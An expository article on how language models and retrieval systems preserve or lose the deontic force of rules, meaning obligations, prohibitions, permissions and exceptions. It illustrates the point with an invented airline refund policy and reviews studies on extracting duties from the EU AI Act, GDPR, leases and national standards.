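# Whether language models preserve the deontic force of retrieved text

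## What kind of force a rule has, and how a text can lose it

The deontic force of a rule is whether it requires, forbids, permits or recommends an action. Laws, company policies and safety documents contain many such rules, and their force depends mostly on a few small words, such as "must", "may", "shall", "not" and "unless". If a writer changes one of these words, the sentence usually still reads well and keeps its topic, but it can give someone a new duty or remove a protection.

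Many people now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out what such documents require of them. Some companies also let these programs act on the documents, for instance by issuing refunds or changing bookings. The model often gets the rule through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step picks passages out of a collection, such as a policy manual. These passages are added to the model's context, the text it works from when it writes. The model then answers from them as well as from what it learned in training.

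An invented refund policy for an airline is enough to show what can go wrong on the way:

> Agents must not refund a ticket after departure, unless the airline cancelled the flight. A supervisor may approve a refund in other cases.

"Agents" here means customer-service staff, or software doing the same job. The policy is easy to read, but it involves two parties and contains a prohibition, a condition, an exception and a permission. It also has a gap that most readers fill without noticing.

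### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic studies sentences about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Islamic thinkers had noticed some of its basic patterns by the tenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), but its modern symbolic form owes most to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. In *Deontic Logic*, von Wright (1956) left permission undefined and used it to define the other two ideas. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if omitting it is forbidden. Most later logicians start from obligation instead and get the same relations between the three ideas.

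O A means "A is obligatory", P A means "A is permitted" and ¬ means "not", where A is an act such as refunding a ticket. To forbid an act is to require that it not be done, so O ¬A means "A is forbidden".

| Status of the act | With O | With P | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | O A | ¬P ¬A | The agent must refund the ticket. |
| Forbidden | O ¬A | ¬P A | The agent must not refund the ticket. |
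| Permitted | ¬O ¬A | P A | The agent may refund the ticket. |
| Not obligatory | ¬O A | P ¬A | The agent need not refund the ticket. |
| Optional | ¬O A and ¬O ¬A | P A and P ¬A | The agent may refund the ticket or not, as they choose. |

"Must not" and "need not" look alike, but they negate different things. "Must not" (O ¬A) negates the act, so the agent has a duty not to refund the ticket, while "need not" (¬O A) negates the duty, so the agent has no duty to refund it. English makes the two easy to confuse because "must" and "have to" mean nearly the same thing until they are negated. "You must not refund it" forbids the refund, while "you do not have to refund it" means only that the refund isn't required.

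A forbidden act cannot also be obligatory, so O ¬A implies ¬O A. Von Wright defended this principle on the ground that ordinary speakers refuse to call one act both forbidden and obligatory. The reverse implication fails. "You are not required to use the internet" does not imply that you are not allowed to use it, and *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) includes this invalid inference among its test items for language models.

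Specialists, too, can mistake the absence of a duty for a prohibition. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak (2025) translated parts of the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence into logic. One article requires providers of high-risk systems to take corrective action when they have reason to think that a system breaks the rules. The translation adds that if the system complies, the provider "must not take any corrective actions". Lawniczak concedes in a footnote that "need not" might be the better reading. It surely is, since a duty to repair faulty systems gives no reason to ban improvements to sound ones.

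Everything obligatory is also permitted, so saying only that an act is permitted (P A) leaves open whether it is optional. Von Wright illustrates this with a railway carriage. In the smoking compartment, a passenger may smoke or refrain, so smoking is optional. In the non-smoking compartment, refraining is also permitted, but only because it is compulsory. When a policy's author writes that a supervisor "may approve" a refund, readers normally assume the supervisor is also free to refuse.

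(Deontic logic also has well-known paradoxes, several of them about the word "or", which matter once a model has to draw conclusions from a rule.)

"May" and "must" can also be epistemic modals, which express what is possible or certain given the evidence. "She must be an expert", an example from Ozeki and colleagues, states a conclusion rather than a duty. "Agents may refund tickets after departure" is a permission in a policy manual but a warning in an audit of common mistakes. If a search step returns only that sentence, the model lacks the context needed to distinguish the two meanings.

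### Who, when, unless, and how strongly

A sentence can keep its modal verb and still become a different rule. ISO 29148, an international standard for writing system and software requirements, gives a fair idea of what else must be preserved. In *ReqSeek*, Habib, Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues (2026) describe its pattern: a condition, a subject, a modal verb, an action, its object and a constraint. They warn that a modal verb alone does not make a sentence a requirement. One of their examples requires a radar system, at sea state 1 (nearly flat water), to detect targets out to 100 nautical miles. Without the sea-state condition, the manufacturer would have to provide the same range in a storm.

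The subject of a sentence usually names the bearer, the person, organisation or system that the rule binds or entitles. But the subject of a contract requirement may be a radar set, which cannot be liable for a breach. Lawniczak found that the subject of "shall" in the AI Act is sometimes a high-risk system and sometimes its provider. One party's failure can also create another party's duty. If a body that certifies AI systems stops meeting its requirements, the authority that appointed it has to restrict, suspend or withdraw the appointment. A paraphrase that confuses the two parties puts that duty on the wrong one.

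A rule's condition can depend on what somebody believes. The duty to take corrective action begins when a provider has "reason to consider" that a system breaks the rules, whether or not it does. A summary that says "if the system breaks the rules" changes when the duty begins, so a provider with strong suspicions but no proof could wait.

An exception is a circumstance in which a rule that would otherwise apply does not. The ISO pattern has no slot for exceptions, which may be part of why they go missing so easily. The European Commission's *Article 26*, the official web page for the part of the AI Act that covers deployers (organisations that use high-risk systems), has a short summary above the legal text, and the two differ. According to the summary, deployers must keep logs for at least six months. The article limits this to logs under the deployer's control and makes an exception where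 other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The summary also requires deployers to report "any risks or incidents", while the article refers to serious incidents and to risks that another article defines. In the summary, users of systems that identify people from recorded footage must "obtain" an authorisation within 48 hours, but in the article they must "request" one.

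This is not a serious fault in the page, because it carries a notice that the summaries are not binding. But a search step could easily return a summary without the notice, and the model would then work from slightly different duties than those in the binding text.

Strength is harder to put into symbols, because O and P cannot express a recommendation. The best-known scale comes from the RFCs, the series of documents that includes the internet's technical standards. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines MUST as an absolute requirement and MUST NOT as an absolute prohibition. SHOULD is weaker. There may be valid reasons to ignore the item, but anyone who does so must first understand and weigh the implications. SHOULD NOT sets the same condition for doing something the text advises against. MAY means "truly optional", which in symbols is P A together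 with P ¬A. Even a MAY can create an obligation, since a product that omits an optional feature must still be able to communicate with products that include it.

Leiba (2017) clarified in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* that the key words have their defined meanings only in capitals and their ordinary English meanings otherwise. Software that converts text to lower case before indexing it would therefore erase the distinction. Leiba also notes that plenty of binding text uses none of the key words, so searching for capitals would miss it.

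### "Shall" and "may" in the AI Act

Legislators seldom define their modal verbs, so readers have to infer the meanings from usage. According to Lawniczak, the AI Act mainly uses "shall" for obligations, "shall not" for prohibitions, and "may" or "is empowered to" for permissions. Article 26 mostly follows this pattern. Deployers "shall assign" human oversight to competent people. A public authority that finds a system missing from the EU's register "shall not use" it. Member States "may introduce" stricter laws on identifying people from recorded footage.

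Exceptions to the pattern are frequent enough to make a simple word search unreliable. Lawniczak notes that "shall" can also have a performative or constitutive function, where the sentence creates a legal state of affairs instead of telling anyone to act. Under Article 26, a bank that follows the governance rules of financial law "shall be deemed" to have met its monitoring duty, which relieves the bank of work. The reporting duty "shall not cover" sensitive operational data of law-enforcement authorities, which makes an exception to the duty and forbids nothing. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, contains similar cases. For example, it says that AI used only for things like convenience or quality control "shall not qualify" as a safety component, which is part of a definition and not a prohibition.

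"May" also has more than one meaning. Deployers have to inform the provider and the authorities when use of a system "may result in" a risk, where "may" is epistemic. Elsewhere in the same article, a negated "may" forbids. It "shall be ensured" that law-enforcement authorities take no decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the output of such an identification system, and the words used are that no such decision "may be taken". If A is taking such a decision, this is ¬P A, and so O ¬A. The sentence also imposes a duty to ensure this, but doesn't say who has that duty.

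The amendment's drafters guarded against misreadings of force. One new provision says that certain companies "may exceptionally process" sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, then adds that it creates no obligation to look for bias, apparently because someone expected "may" to be read as "must". Another provision obliges companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, then adds a "need not" to prevent an overly broad reading of that duty, stating that it does not require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

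A sentence's force also depends on where it appears in a text. The European Commission's style guide distinguishes modal verbs in a law's enacting terms from those elsewhere in it, as the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) notes on its help page *Where can I find guidance on the use of ‘shall’, ‘must’, ‘should’*. In the amendment's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, "should" is the usual verb, even for the date on which the law enters into force. Reading this "should" as a SHOULD on Bradner's scale would be a mistake.

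A rule's force also depends on whether it has taken effect. The duties in Article 26 do not apply yet. They begin on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for the other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Article 113 sets these dates, so a search that returns only the official text of Article 26 shows duties worded with "shall" and no sign that they are not yet in effect.

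### The refund rule in symbols, and six distortions of it

Let D mean that the scheduled departure time has passed and C that the airline cancelled the flight. ("After departure" has to mean after the scheduled time, because a cancelled flight never departs and the exception could otherwise never apply.) R is refunding the ticket, and V is approving a refund. A small letter after O or P marks the bearer, a for the agent and s for the supervisor. ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then".

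- Prohibition: D ∧ ¬C → Oₐ ¬R
- Permission: D ∧ ¬C → Pₛ V

If the airline cancelled the flight, the prohibition no longer applies. Other rules, such as consumer law, determine whether the agent then has to pay.

The two lines leave a gap when a supervisor approves a late refund. The policy's author must have meant to let the agent pay it, since the approval would otherwise achieve nothing, yet the first line still gives Oₐ ¬R, which contradicts Pₐ R. Approval has to work as a second, unwritten exception. Logicians have better ways to handle exceptions than adding conditions in front of an arrow, but the two lines are enough to show what small changes do.

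| Change | Altered sentence | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition becomes "need not" | Agents need not refund a ticket after departure, unless the airline cancelled the flight. | D ∧ ¬C → ¬Oₐ R |
| Permission becomes duty | A supervisor must approve a refund in other cases. | D ∧ ¬C → Oₛ V |
| Exception dropped | Agents must not refund a ticket after departure. | D → Oₐ ¬R |
| Condition widened | Agents must not refund a ticket after booking, unless the airline cancelled the flight. | ¬C → Oₐ ¬R |
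| Bearer swapped | An agent may approve a refund in other cases. | D ∧ ¬C → Pₐ V |
| "Must" becomes "should" | Agents should not refund a ticket after departure, unless the airline cancelled the flight. | none in O and P |

"Need not" costs the airline money, because an agent who follows it can refund any late ticket. It is also the hardest of the six to catch by logic. A prohibition implies the absence of a duty, so the altered line follows from the original even though it no longer forbids anything. A checker who asks only whether the new line is true under the policy will pass it.

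When the supervisor's permission becomes a duty, the supervisor can no longer refuse late claims, and the airline pays every one.

Dropping the exception shifts the loss to passengers. A passenger whose flight the airline cancelled asks for a refund, and the agent says the policy forbids it. The passenger has probably never seen the policy and has no way to check, while the agent believes they are following the rules. Widening the condition hurts a larger group, because it affects everyone who gives up a ticket weeks before the flight. If the exception had been widened instead, from "cancelled" to "cancelled or delayed", the loss would have fallen on the airline.

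Changing the rule's bearer lets agents approve their own refunds without a second person checking them. It also harms honest agents, because anyone who relied on the altered sentence has broken the real policy and may be held responsible.

On Bradner's scale, "should not" conflicts with "must not", because SHOULD NOT admits that there may be good reasons for the act and MUST NOT admits none. It looks like the mildest change because in everyday English a person who must not do something presumably should not do it either. But an agent under the weaker rule can start looking for reasons to make an exception. Passengers who argue then get their money, while those who accept a first refusal lose out and the airline bears the cost.

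Real rewording usually makes more than one change. "Refunds are generally unavailable after departure" could appear on any airline's help page. It has no bearer and no modal verb, it omits the cancellation and the supervisor, and "generally" implies exceptions without specifying any. A passenger whose flight was cancelled might well read it and not ask for a refund.

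## Identifying obligations, prohibitions and permissions in a document

To tell whether a search or a summary has changed a rule, someone first has to label each clause of the original with its force, its bearer and its trigger, the word or phrase that signals the force. The refund policy is only two sentences long, so a person can easily find its triggers, "must not" and "may". But *Lost in EU Regulation?* (Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues, 2025) found 729 sentences in the AI Act alone that contain "shall", "must" or a similar word, and many companies have to follow several such laws at once.

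### Why the label depends on the party

LexDeMod, a dataset of lease contracts, is old for this field, but it handles the bearer of an obligation better than some newer work. Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues built it from 23 leases filed publicly with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (*Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language*, 2022). Crowd workers who passed a qualification test labelled about 7,000 sentences, each from the point of view of one named party. "Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord" is an obligation for the tenant and an entitlement for the landlord, so the workers saw such a sentence twice, once for each party.

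Labels that don't show which party has each obligation would be of little use to the people who sign leases. If a tenant asks a chatbot for their obligations and it returns every sentence labeled "obligation", the list will include the repairs the landlord has to make.

LexDeMod has six labels, plus "none". Obligation, prohibition and permission have their usual meanings, and an entitlement is a right to have or do something. "No entitlement" means that a party lacks a right, and "no obligation" means that it lacks a duty, which distinguishes "need not" from "must not".

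The trigger alone often doesn't determine the label. "Shall" made up 45% of the triggers that workers marked, and it could signal an obligation, an entitlement or the absence of either. Contracts also create duties without modal verbs, for instance when a tenant "agrees" to pay or a landlord "is responsible for" the structure of the house. Expressions without a modal verb made up a fifth of the triggers.

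Sancheti and colleagues trained several language models, all much smaller than today's, on two tasks: giving all the labels that apply to a party in a sentence, and marking the trigger words along with their labels. The best model, RoBERTa-large, gave exactly the right labels for 77% of the test sentences. When they trained it without specifying the party, this fell to 49%. Some of that drop follows from the design, because a model given the same sentence twice with different correct answers has to get one of them wrong. But software that ignores the party would also give wrong labels to someone reading a real lease.

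Results also varied by label. F1, the usual measure, combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the true labels that it finds). On a scale of 0 to 100, RoBERTa-large scored 89 for permissions and 86 for obligations, but only 67 for prohibitions and 64 for "no entitlement". Sancheti and colleagues think permissions are easy because leases mostly use "may" for them, while the negation in a prohibition can be elsewhere in the sentence, as in "neither lessor nor lessee may". The workers also agreed less on prohibitions (0.44) than on obligations (0.82), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels it was scored against.

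Marking the triggers was harder. F1 was 73 for finding the right words and 60 for also labeling them correctly, so the model often found a trigger but mislabeled its force.

### Extracting duties from regulations

Newer systems mostly give written instructions to a general model instead of training one for the task. Dal Pont and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on three EU laws: the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. A keyword search first selected sentences with "shall", "must", "should", "has" or "have to". The model then classified each sentence by its function, using the surrounding text as context.

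In the AI Act, 634 of the 729 sentences were classed as obligations or prohibitions. Most of the others were constitutive statements, which don't require anyone to act. A keyword count would have included all 729, overstating the number of duties by about 15%. The distinction is not always obvious. The Digital Services Act says that a national regulator "shall be responsible for" supervision, which Dal Pont and colleagues count as constitutive, but in LexDeMod the same phrase is among the ten most common triggers for an obligation. Both readings seem right for their own texts, since the phrase can either establish an office or require someone to do a task such as fixing a roof. But a classifier that has learned one convention will make errors when judged by the other.

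Four legal experts checked samples of 30 sentences per law. Two experts reviewed each sentence, and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it. The model scored 84% on classifying sentences by type of statement. When it then broke each duty into parts, it correctly identified who bore the duty in over 99% of the AI Act sample, 95% of the Digital Services Act sample and 74% of the GDPR sample. For preconditions, which here include exceptions, the scores were 89%, 74% and 45% respectively.

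The two experts gave the same verdict on only 48% of those GDPR items. They both accepted 45% of the model's answers, both rejected about 3%, perhaps a single sentence, and split over the rest. The score is low mainly because lawyers disagree about what counts as a precondition. The model probably did better on the AI Act partly because most of the examples in its prompt came from that law.

Nair and Anish (2026), in *From Regulation to Requirements*, asked a slightly different question, whether a clause implies something that software has to do. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on all 972 clauses of the GDPR and the AI Act. Its mistakes were mostly clauses it wrongly flagged as implying a software requirement, 61 in the GDPR and 113 in the AI Act. One was a GDPR clause against restricting the free movement of personal data within the EU. It sounds like an instruction to a computer system, but the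 human annotators read it as a principle for legislation. When GPT-5 then wrote software requirements from the clauses, it did worst on those with exceptions or conditions and on those that grant rights. One requirement got the lowest possible mark because it required the system to "respect the conditions referred to in paragraphs 2 and 4" without stating those conditions.

*PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) used a smaller model, Mistral 7B, to label 443 rules of the Asian Institute of Technology, as a step towards translating them into logic. The model got 87% right, while always answering "obligation" would have scored 70%. It read 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. These were more than a third of its errors, and the same mistake would be expensive in the refund case.

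The same system did badly on LexDeMod, where its average F1 across labels fell from 0.81 to 0.37 and its F1 for permissions was 0.04. Kaewsawee and colleagues attribute the drop to the vocabulary of leases, which they say grant permissions with "shall be entitled". In LexDeMod, however, that phrase signals an entitlement and permissions mostly use "may", so the test presumably merged the two labels. If it did, "Tenant shall pay the rent" would count as a permission for the landlord, and a classifier that labels whole sentences without considering the party could hardly label it correctly.

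A system can also have good precision and still miss many duties. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, extracted obligations from rules of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), using a grammatical parser to find candidates and a language model to check them. They read 66 of the results and judged 95% correct, but a second pass over the rules found 49% more duties. This system also had trouble identifying bearers. It treated a sentence about what the "EPA may publish" as binding on the companies that the agency regulates.

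### Spotting the wrong modal verb in a draft

All this assumes that the text uses the right modal verb. China has more than 40,000 national standards in force, and reviewers of new drafts have to check that each clause has its intended strength. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*, tested whether models can do this. They planted 7,306 errors of 25 types in 488 standards. Seven of the types concern modal strength, such as "should" or "may" in place of "shall", "should not" in place of "shall not", and vague phrases like "as far as possible". Fourteen models then reviewed the complete documents. A finding counted only if the model identified both the right section and the right type of error.

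The best models, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, each found about 42% of the modal errors, and the weakest model found 13%. Errors of document structure and scope were much easier to find, with best scores of 76% and 82%.

Some of the modal errors may be impossible to find. If someone changes "shall" to "should" in a clause about where to print a serial number, the result is a sensible recommendation, and only the original shows that the committee meant it as a requirement. Human reviewers found 83% of all the planted errors, against 52% for the best model, so most errors overall can be found. But Wang and colleagues give no separate human score for modal strength, and it may well be lower. The strict scoring also leaves out some partial successes, since models located the faulty section more often than they named the fault.

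Wang and colleagues built a system that divides up the work of finding errors. One model call reads the whole document, others search for particular kinds of error, and a keyword scan pulls out every sentence with a modal verb for separate judgement. With GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, this division raised the share of all errors found from 51% to 73%.

These models were instructed to look for errors. A model answering an ordinary question from a faulty document would presumably detect fewer of them.

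### Deontological Keyword Bias

A model could do fairly well on many of these tasks by reacting to the modal verb and ignoring the rest of the sentence. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (Park, Lee and Choi, 2025) measures how far models do this, using two main sets of sentences. The role set pairs a role with something that the role requires: "I am a laboratory testing technician. So I keep samples sealed until testing." The everyday set has no such duties: "I put extra protein powder in my daughter's shake after her run."

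GPT-4 then wrote versions with "must", "should", "ought to" or "have to" inserted, about 440 sentences for each condition. The models had to answer 1 if a sentence was "deontic", considering its context and meaning, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentage of sentences that got a 1.

| Model | Everyday, no modal | Everyday, modal added | Everyday, negated modal | Role, no modal | Role, modal added | Role, negated modal |
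|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 98 | 98 | 6 | 99 | 89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 96 | 97 | 23 | 99 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 86 | 87 | 6 | 93 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 54 | 59 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 89 | 69 | 90 | 100 | 86 |
| Qwen2 7B | 2 | 88 | 92 | 39 | 97 | 82 |

Adding a modal verb raised the rate for everyday sentences from almost zero to between 54% and 98%. The paper's abstract reports over 90%, which is true only of the two OpenAI models. "Must" had the largest effect, averaging 86%, and "have to" the smallest, averaging 64%.

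Park and colleagues report that negated forms had a slightly stronger effect on the everyday sentences. Four of the six models do show a small rise, but Gemma's fall of 20 points leaves the average slightly lower. Calling a negated sentence deontic is correct, because "I must not" and "I don't have to" are both about what someone is obliged to do. The question therefore doesn't test whether a model confuses the two, which is the error that would matter in a policy manual.

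A hundred people also rated how clearly sentences implied an obligation, with each person rating five pairs of sentences with and without "must". Adding "must" raised their mean rating from 1.90 to 3.33 for everyday sentences and from 3.11 to 4.17 for role sentences. It raised GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90 and from 0.30 to 4.95. The two scales may not match, because the paper gives the range as 0 to 5 in one place and as 1 to 5 for participants in another, but GPT-4o's ratings still rose much more than people's.

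Park and colleagues treat "obligation" as the wrong answer for the test sentence "I must play with the boy's cars" because no moral or legal duty lies behind it. But the prompt asked about the sentence, which does seem to say that the speaker has a duty, and a logician would write it as O A whether or not the duty is real. The human raters apparently leaned the same way, since they put the everyday sentences with "must" above the middle of the scale.

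Two of the paper's other results support this objection. First, when asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and a third model, Exaone 8B, answered no for nearly all the everyday sentences, with or without a modal verb. Second, the answers changed when Park and colleagues showed the models two sentences that counted as obligations and two that did not, and asked them to explain their reasoning. On average, the share of everyday sentences with a modal verb that the models called obligations fell from 88% to 28%, while the share for role sentences stayed at 95%. GPT-4o's share for the everyday sentences fell from 62% to 8%, though the 62% is puzzling because GPT-4o scored 98% on what looks like the same test in the main experiment. The examples probably taught the models what the experimenters meant by an obligation.

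The objection doesn't explain everything. "I must happily attend the pride parade" expresses enthusiasm, but the paper reports that many models call such sentences obligations. GPT-4o mini still classified about half of the everyday sentences as obligations after seeing the examples. Asking models to reason without giving them examples did not reliably help. Replacing the modal verb with a weaker one, such as "encourage", removed the false positives, but GPT-4o then found no obligations among the role sentences either. This is unsurprising, because "I encourage keeping samples sealed" no longer states a duty.

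The effect also largely disappeared when models had to apply a duty. In 110 short stories, something prevents a person from keeping a commitment, such as a family emergency on the day they promised to volunteer at a food bank. Adding "must" made little difference to the models' answers about whether the person still had to comply.

So the bias is probably smaller than the headline numbers, and the models are from 2024. It may do little harm in a policy manual, where "must" normally states a duty. It is riskier in mixed search results. If a search returns a passenger's email saying "you must refund me", a model that collects obligations could list that demand beside the airline's own rules.

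### Choosing a method

An organisation that wants to label its own documents can use keyword rules, a trained classifier or a prompted model.

Keyword rules need almost no computing power, and their results are easy to explain. On LexDeMod, they had a precision of 80% but a recall of only 47%, because nobody can list every phrase that creates a duty. RegData, a common measure of the amount of US regulation, counts "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required". Fan and Yao cite critics who object that it ignores waivers and exemptions, and that it does not separate an agency's own duties from those of the companies it regulates.

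A trained classifier handles varied wording better, but it needs thousands of labelled sentences and may fail on unfamiliar documents. The LexDeMod model's F1 fell from 78 on leases to 48 on employment contracts, partly because it had learned to look for tenants and landlords. Training it with random placeholders in place of the party names raised the score on employment contracts to 65. The labels are also fixed in advance. LexDeMod has none for recommendations, so a "should" gets either another label or none. *ComplianceNLP* (2026) describes a system for checking compliance with financial regulation, and that system's classifier does have a label for recommendations.

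A prompted model needs no training data, and changing a label takes only an edit to the prompt. It also seems more accurate than a trained classifier. In Nair and Anish's test, GPT-5 scored an F1 of 0.82 and a trained classifier scored 0.71 on the same 195 clauses. A prompted model's typical errors are false alarms and, in small models, permissions mislabelled as duties. A model may also reword what it extracts. To discourage this, the prompt in *EURO-5K* (2026), a benchmark on reporting duties in EU law, asks for the exact sentence or the word "None".

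Many systems run a keyword search first to save money, but text the search misses never reaches the model. Dal Pont and colleagues' keyword list omits "may", so it would miss a prohibition worded only with "may not". The search also saves very little money now. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI feedback on proposed US rules, used GPT-5 mini to extract obligations, permissions and prohibitions from about 40,000 rule documents for $67.60.

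Most organisations would probably do best to give every sentence to a capable model, together with the article around it, the name of the party, and a few examples in which "shall" imposes no duty. Someone should also read a sample of the sentences the model discarded, because a reviewer who sees only the model's list can remove false alarms but can't find the duties it missed.

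## Retrieving a rule together with its exceptions

Correct labels help little if the search step returns only part of a rule. Most retrieval systems cut documents into passages, often a paragraph or a few hundred words long, and turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They also embed the user's question and pick the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. Many systems also use BM25, an older formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question.

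Both methods measure how similar a passage is to the question, but not whether the passage is complete. An exception is often worded so differently from its rule that a question matches only one of them.

### The refund rule in two passages

A real airline manual might not keep the refund policy in one place. It could have a section on tickets and, forty pages later, a section on disruption:

> 4.2 Agents must not refund a ticket after departure.

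> 11.3 Section 4.2 does not apply if the carrier withdrew the service.

An agent asks a chatbot, "Can I refund a ticket for yesterday's flight?" Section 4.2 shares "refund" and "ticket" with the question, so the search returns it. Section 11.3 contains neither word, so the search may miss it. If it does, the model works from D → Oₐ ¬R, the same rule that results from dropping the exception in a paraphrase, although nobody has reworded anything. The model can quote the manual exactly, give the right section number and still wrongly refuse the refund, so checking the quotation wouldn't reveal the mistake.

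Even the original two-sentence policy can be split between its sentences. "A supervisor may approve a refund in other cases" then becomes its own passage, and a model given only that passage can't determine which cases are the "other" ones.

*GraphCompliance* (Chung, Ko and colleagues, 2025) describes a firm that must delete controlled records within 24 hours but deletes an audit record after 36. Judged by that rule alone, the firm is in breach. But the next paragraph exempts "Class R" records, and a definition in an earlier section puts audit records in that class, so the 24-hour limit did not apply.

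### Larger passages

The simplest remedy is to split documents at their existing divisions. *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) compared ways of splitting the German Civil Code, which has about 2,400 sections, using 525 questions in everyday language. Splitting by whole sections or subsections gave the highest recall. More complex methods that overrode the law's own divisions did worse.

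One of those methods lets a language model choose where to split the text. In § 112, the model separated a rule from its exception. The first sentence gives a minor who has permission to run a business full capacity to make contracts for it, and the second excludes transactions that need the family court's approval. The split did limited harm in the experiment because the system returned the whole section whichever piece matched. A system that returned only the matching piece could wrongly tell a 17-year-old shopkeeper that they may sign any contract the business needs.

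Searching small pieces but returning the whole section therefore seems a sensible default. For example, it keeps § 122 intact, where one subsection creates a duty to pay compensation and the next removes that duty if the injured party should have known of the problem. But it doesn't help with section 11.3 of the airline manual. As *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out, a passage that contains a whole article can still lack the definitions and exceptions in other articles.

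Giving the model the entire document keeps each rule together with its exceptions, which works for a short policy. A long code of rules takes more compute to process, and Prior and colleagues warn that models tend to neglect material in the middle of a long context.

### Following the citations

Another remedy is to follow the document's own cross-references. The system starts with the provisions that the search found and adds every provision they cite, then every provision those cite, until there are no new ones to add. The result is a citation closure, a set that includes every provision cited within it.

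A system that follows citations only forwards from a rule will miss both exceptions, because each exception cites its rule without being cited in return. Section 11.3 of the airline manual cites section 4.2, and the exception in the audit record example refers back to "Paragraph (1)". The system therefore also has to look up which provisions cite the rule.

Some provisions depend on others without citing them. The German code defines "consumer" in § 13, but provisions that use the word needn't mention that section.

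All this requires an index of references, and software doesn't find every reference. Nair and Anish had GPT-5 extract the cross-references from clauses it had judged relevant to software. It found 84% of them in the GDPR (missing 36) and 87% in the AI Act (missing 44), and nearly all the references it extracted were correct. At the GDPR rate, it would find both references in a chain of two only about 71% of the time, assuming misses are independent.

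The missed references were mostly phrased in unusual ways. One was "paragraphs 1 and 2", which refers to other parts of the same article without naming it. Missing such references is worrying because exceptions often take this form. GPT-5 also classified references as definitions, exceptions or neutral, with 93% accuracy for the GDPR and 95% for the AI Act, but Nair and Anish don't report how many of the missed references were exceptions.

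The index has to find a reference and resolve it to the right text. *Bundesrecht* (2026), an open tool for German law, converts citations written in different ways into one standard form and can return the exact item cited instead of the whole section. This saves space, but an item in a list may depend on the words above it. To keep that context, Chung and colleagues carry the opening words, such as "the provider shall notify", down to each item. Their system then attaches the provisions that a candidate cites, and those above and below it in the document, before assessing whether the candidate applies.

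### RefWalk

*Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) tests citation-following on 12 Korean documents with 718 articles, most of them about publicly funded research. The documents range from statutes to a practical manual, and an answer may need a duty from one and a spending limit from another. Of the 231 questions, 56 came from an official help page and a language model wrote the rest.

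RefWalk first has a model extract the question's topic and conditions, such as who is asking and how much money is involved. An embedding search then finds 50 candidate articles, and the system adds articles one citation away from the best ten, at a reduced score. A second model ranks the candidates against the original question, against the topic and conditions alone, and against both together. Each article keeps its best rank of the three, and the top ten go to the model that writes the answer.

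RefWalk follows one citation and stops, so it doesn't compute a full closure, despite the paper's title. Stopping there is sensible because citations connect 654 of the articles and other units in these documents into a single network, and following them without limit could fill the context with irrelevant rules.

The table gives the average share of the necessary articles that appeared in the top ten, and the share of questions for which every necessary article did. Level 2 consists mostly of questions with a condition, and level 4 of questions that combine a condition with further complications, often a second document. PIKE-RAG, LightRAG and HippoRAG-2 are existing retrieval systems.

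| Method | Necessary articles found (%) | All found (%) | All found, level 2 (%) | All found, level 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 34.8 | 25.5 | – | – |
| HippoRAG-2 | 42.6 | 29.9 | 32.1 | 1.8 |
| LightRAG | 45.3 | 32.5 | 38.3 | 1.8 |
| Splitting the question into parts | 50.8 | 33.8 | 40.7 | 3.5 |
| PIKE-RAG | 54.6 | 37.2 | 49.4 | 8.8 |
| Embeddings | 55.9 | 38.5 | 48.1 | 5.3 |
| Embeddings, reranked | 57.9 | 39.0 | – | – |
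| The same, with citations | 60.6 | 43.3 | – | – |
| RefWalk | 63.8 | 45.9 | 59.3 | 10.5 |

Following citations helps modestly. Adding it to the reranked search raised the share of fully covered questions by about four percentage points, and the rest of RefWalk added less than three more. At level 2, RefWalk covered 48 of the 81 questions and PIKE-RAG covered 40. At level 4, the counts were six and five out of 57, a difference too small to be meaningful.

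The figures may slightly understate retrieval performance. Four research administrators checked 60 of the questions, and for a fifth of them, at least two administrators thought the answer key included an unnecessary article. But even after a generous correction, most of the hardest questions would still lack a complete set of retrieved rules.

The benchmark has 26 questions built around an exception, all at level 2, but Ju and Lee don't score them separately. RefWalk's gain at that level suggests that it also does better on these questions. Even a separate score might not be good evidence of how well it finds exceptions in general, because the answer key ties this kind of question to one article, on spending that needs prior approval.

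In one RefWalk example, a research institute has to get approval before changing the budget of an international project, unless the amount changes only because of exchange rates. RefWalk found both relevant articles, and the answer included the exception. However, the exception seems to be written into both articles, so finding either would have been enough to retrieve it.

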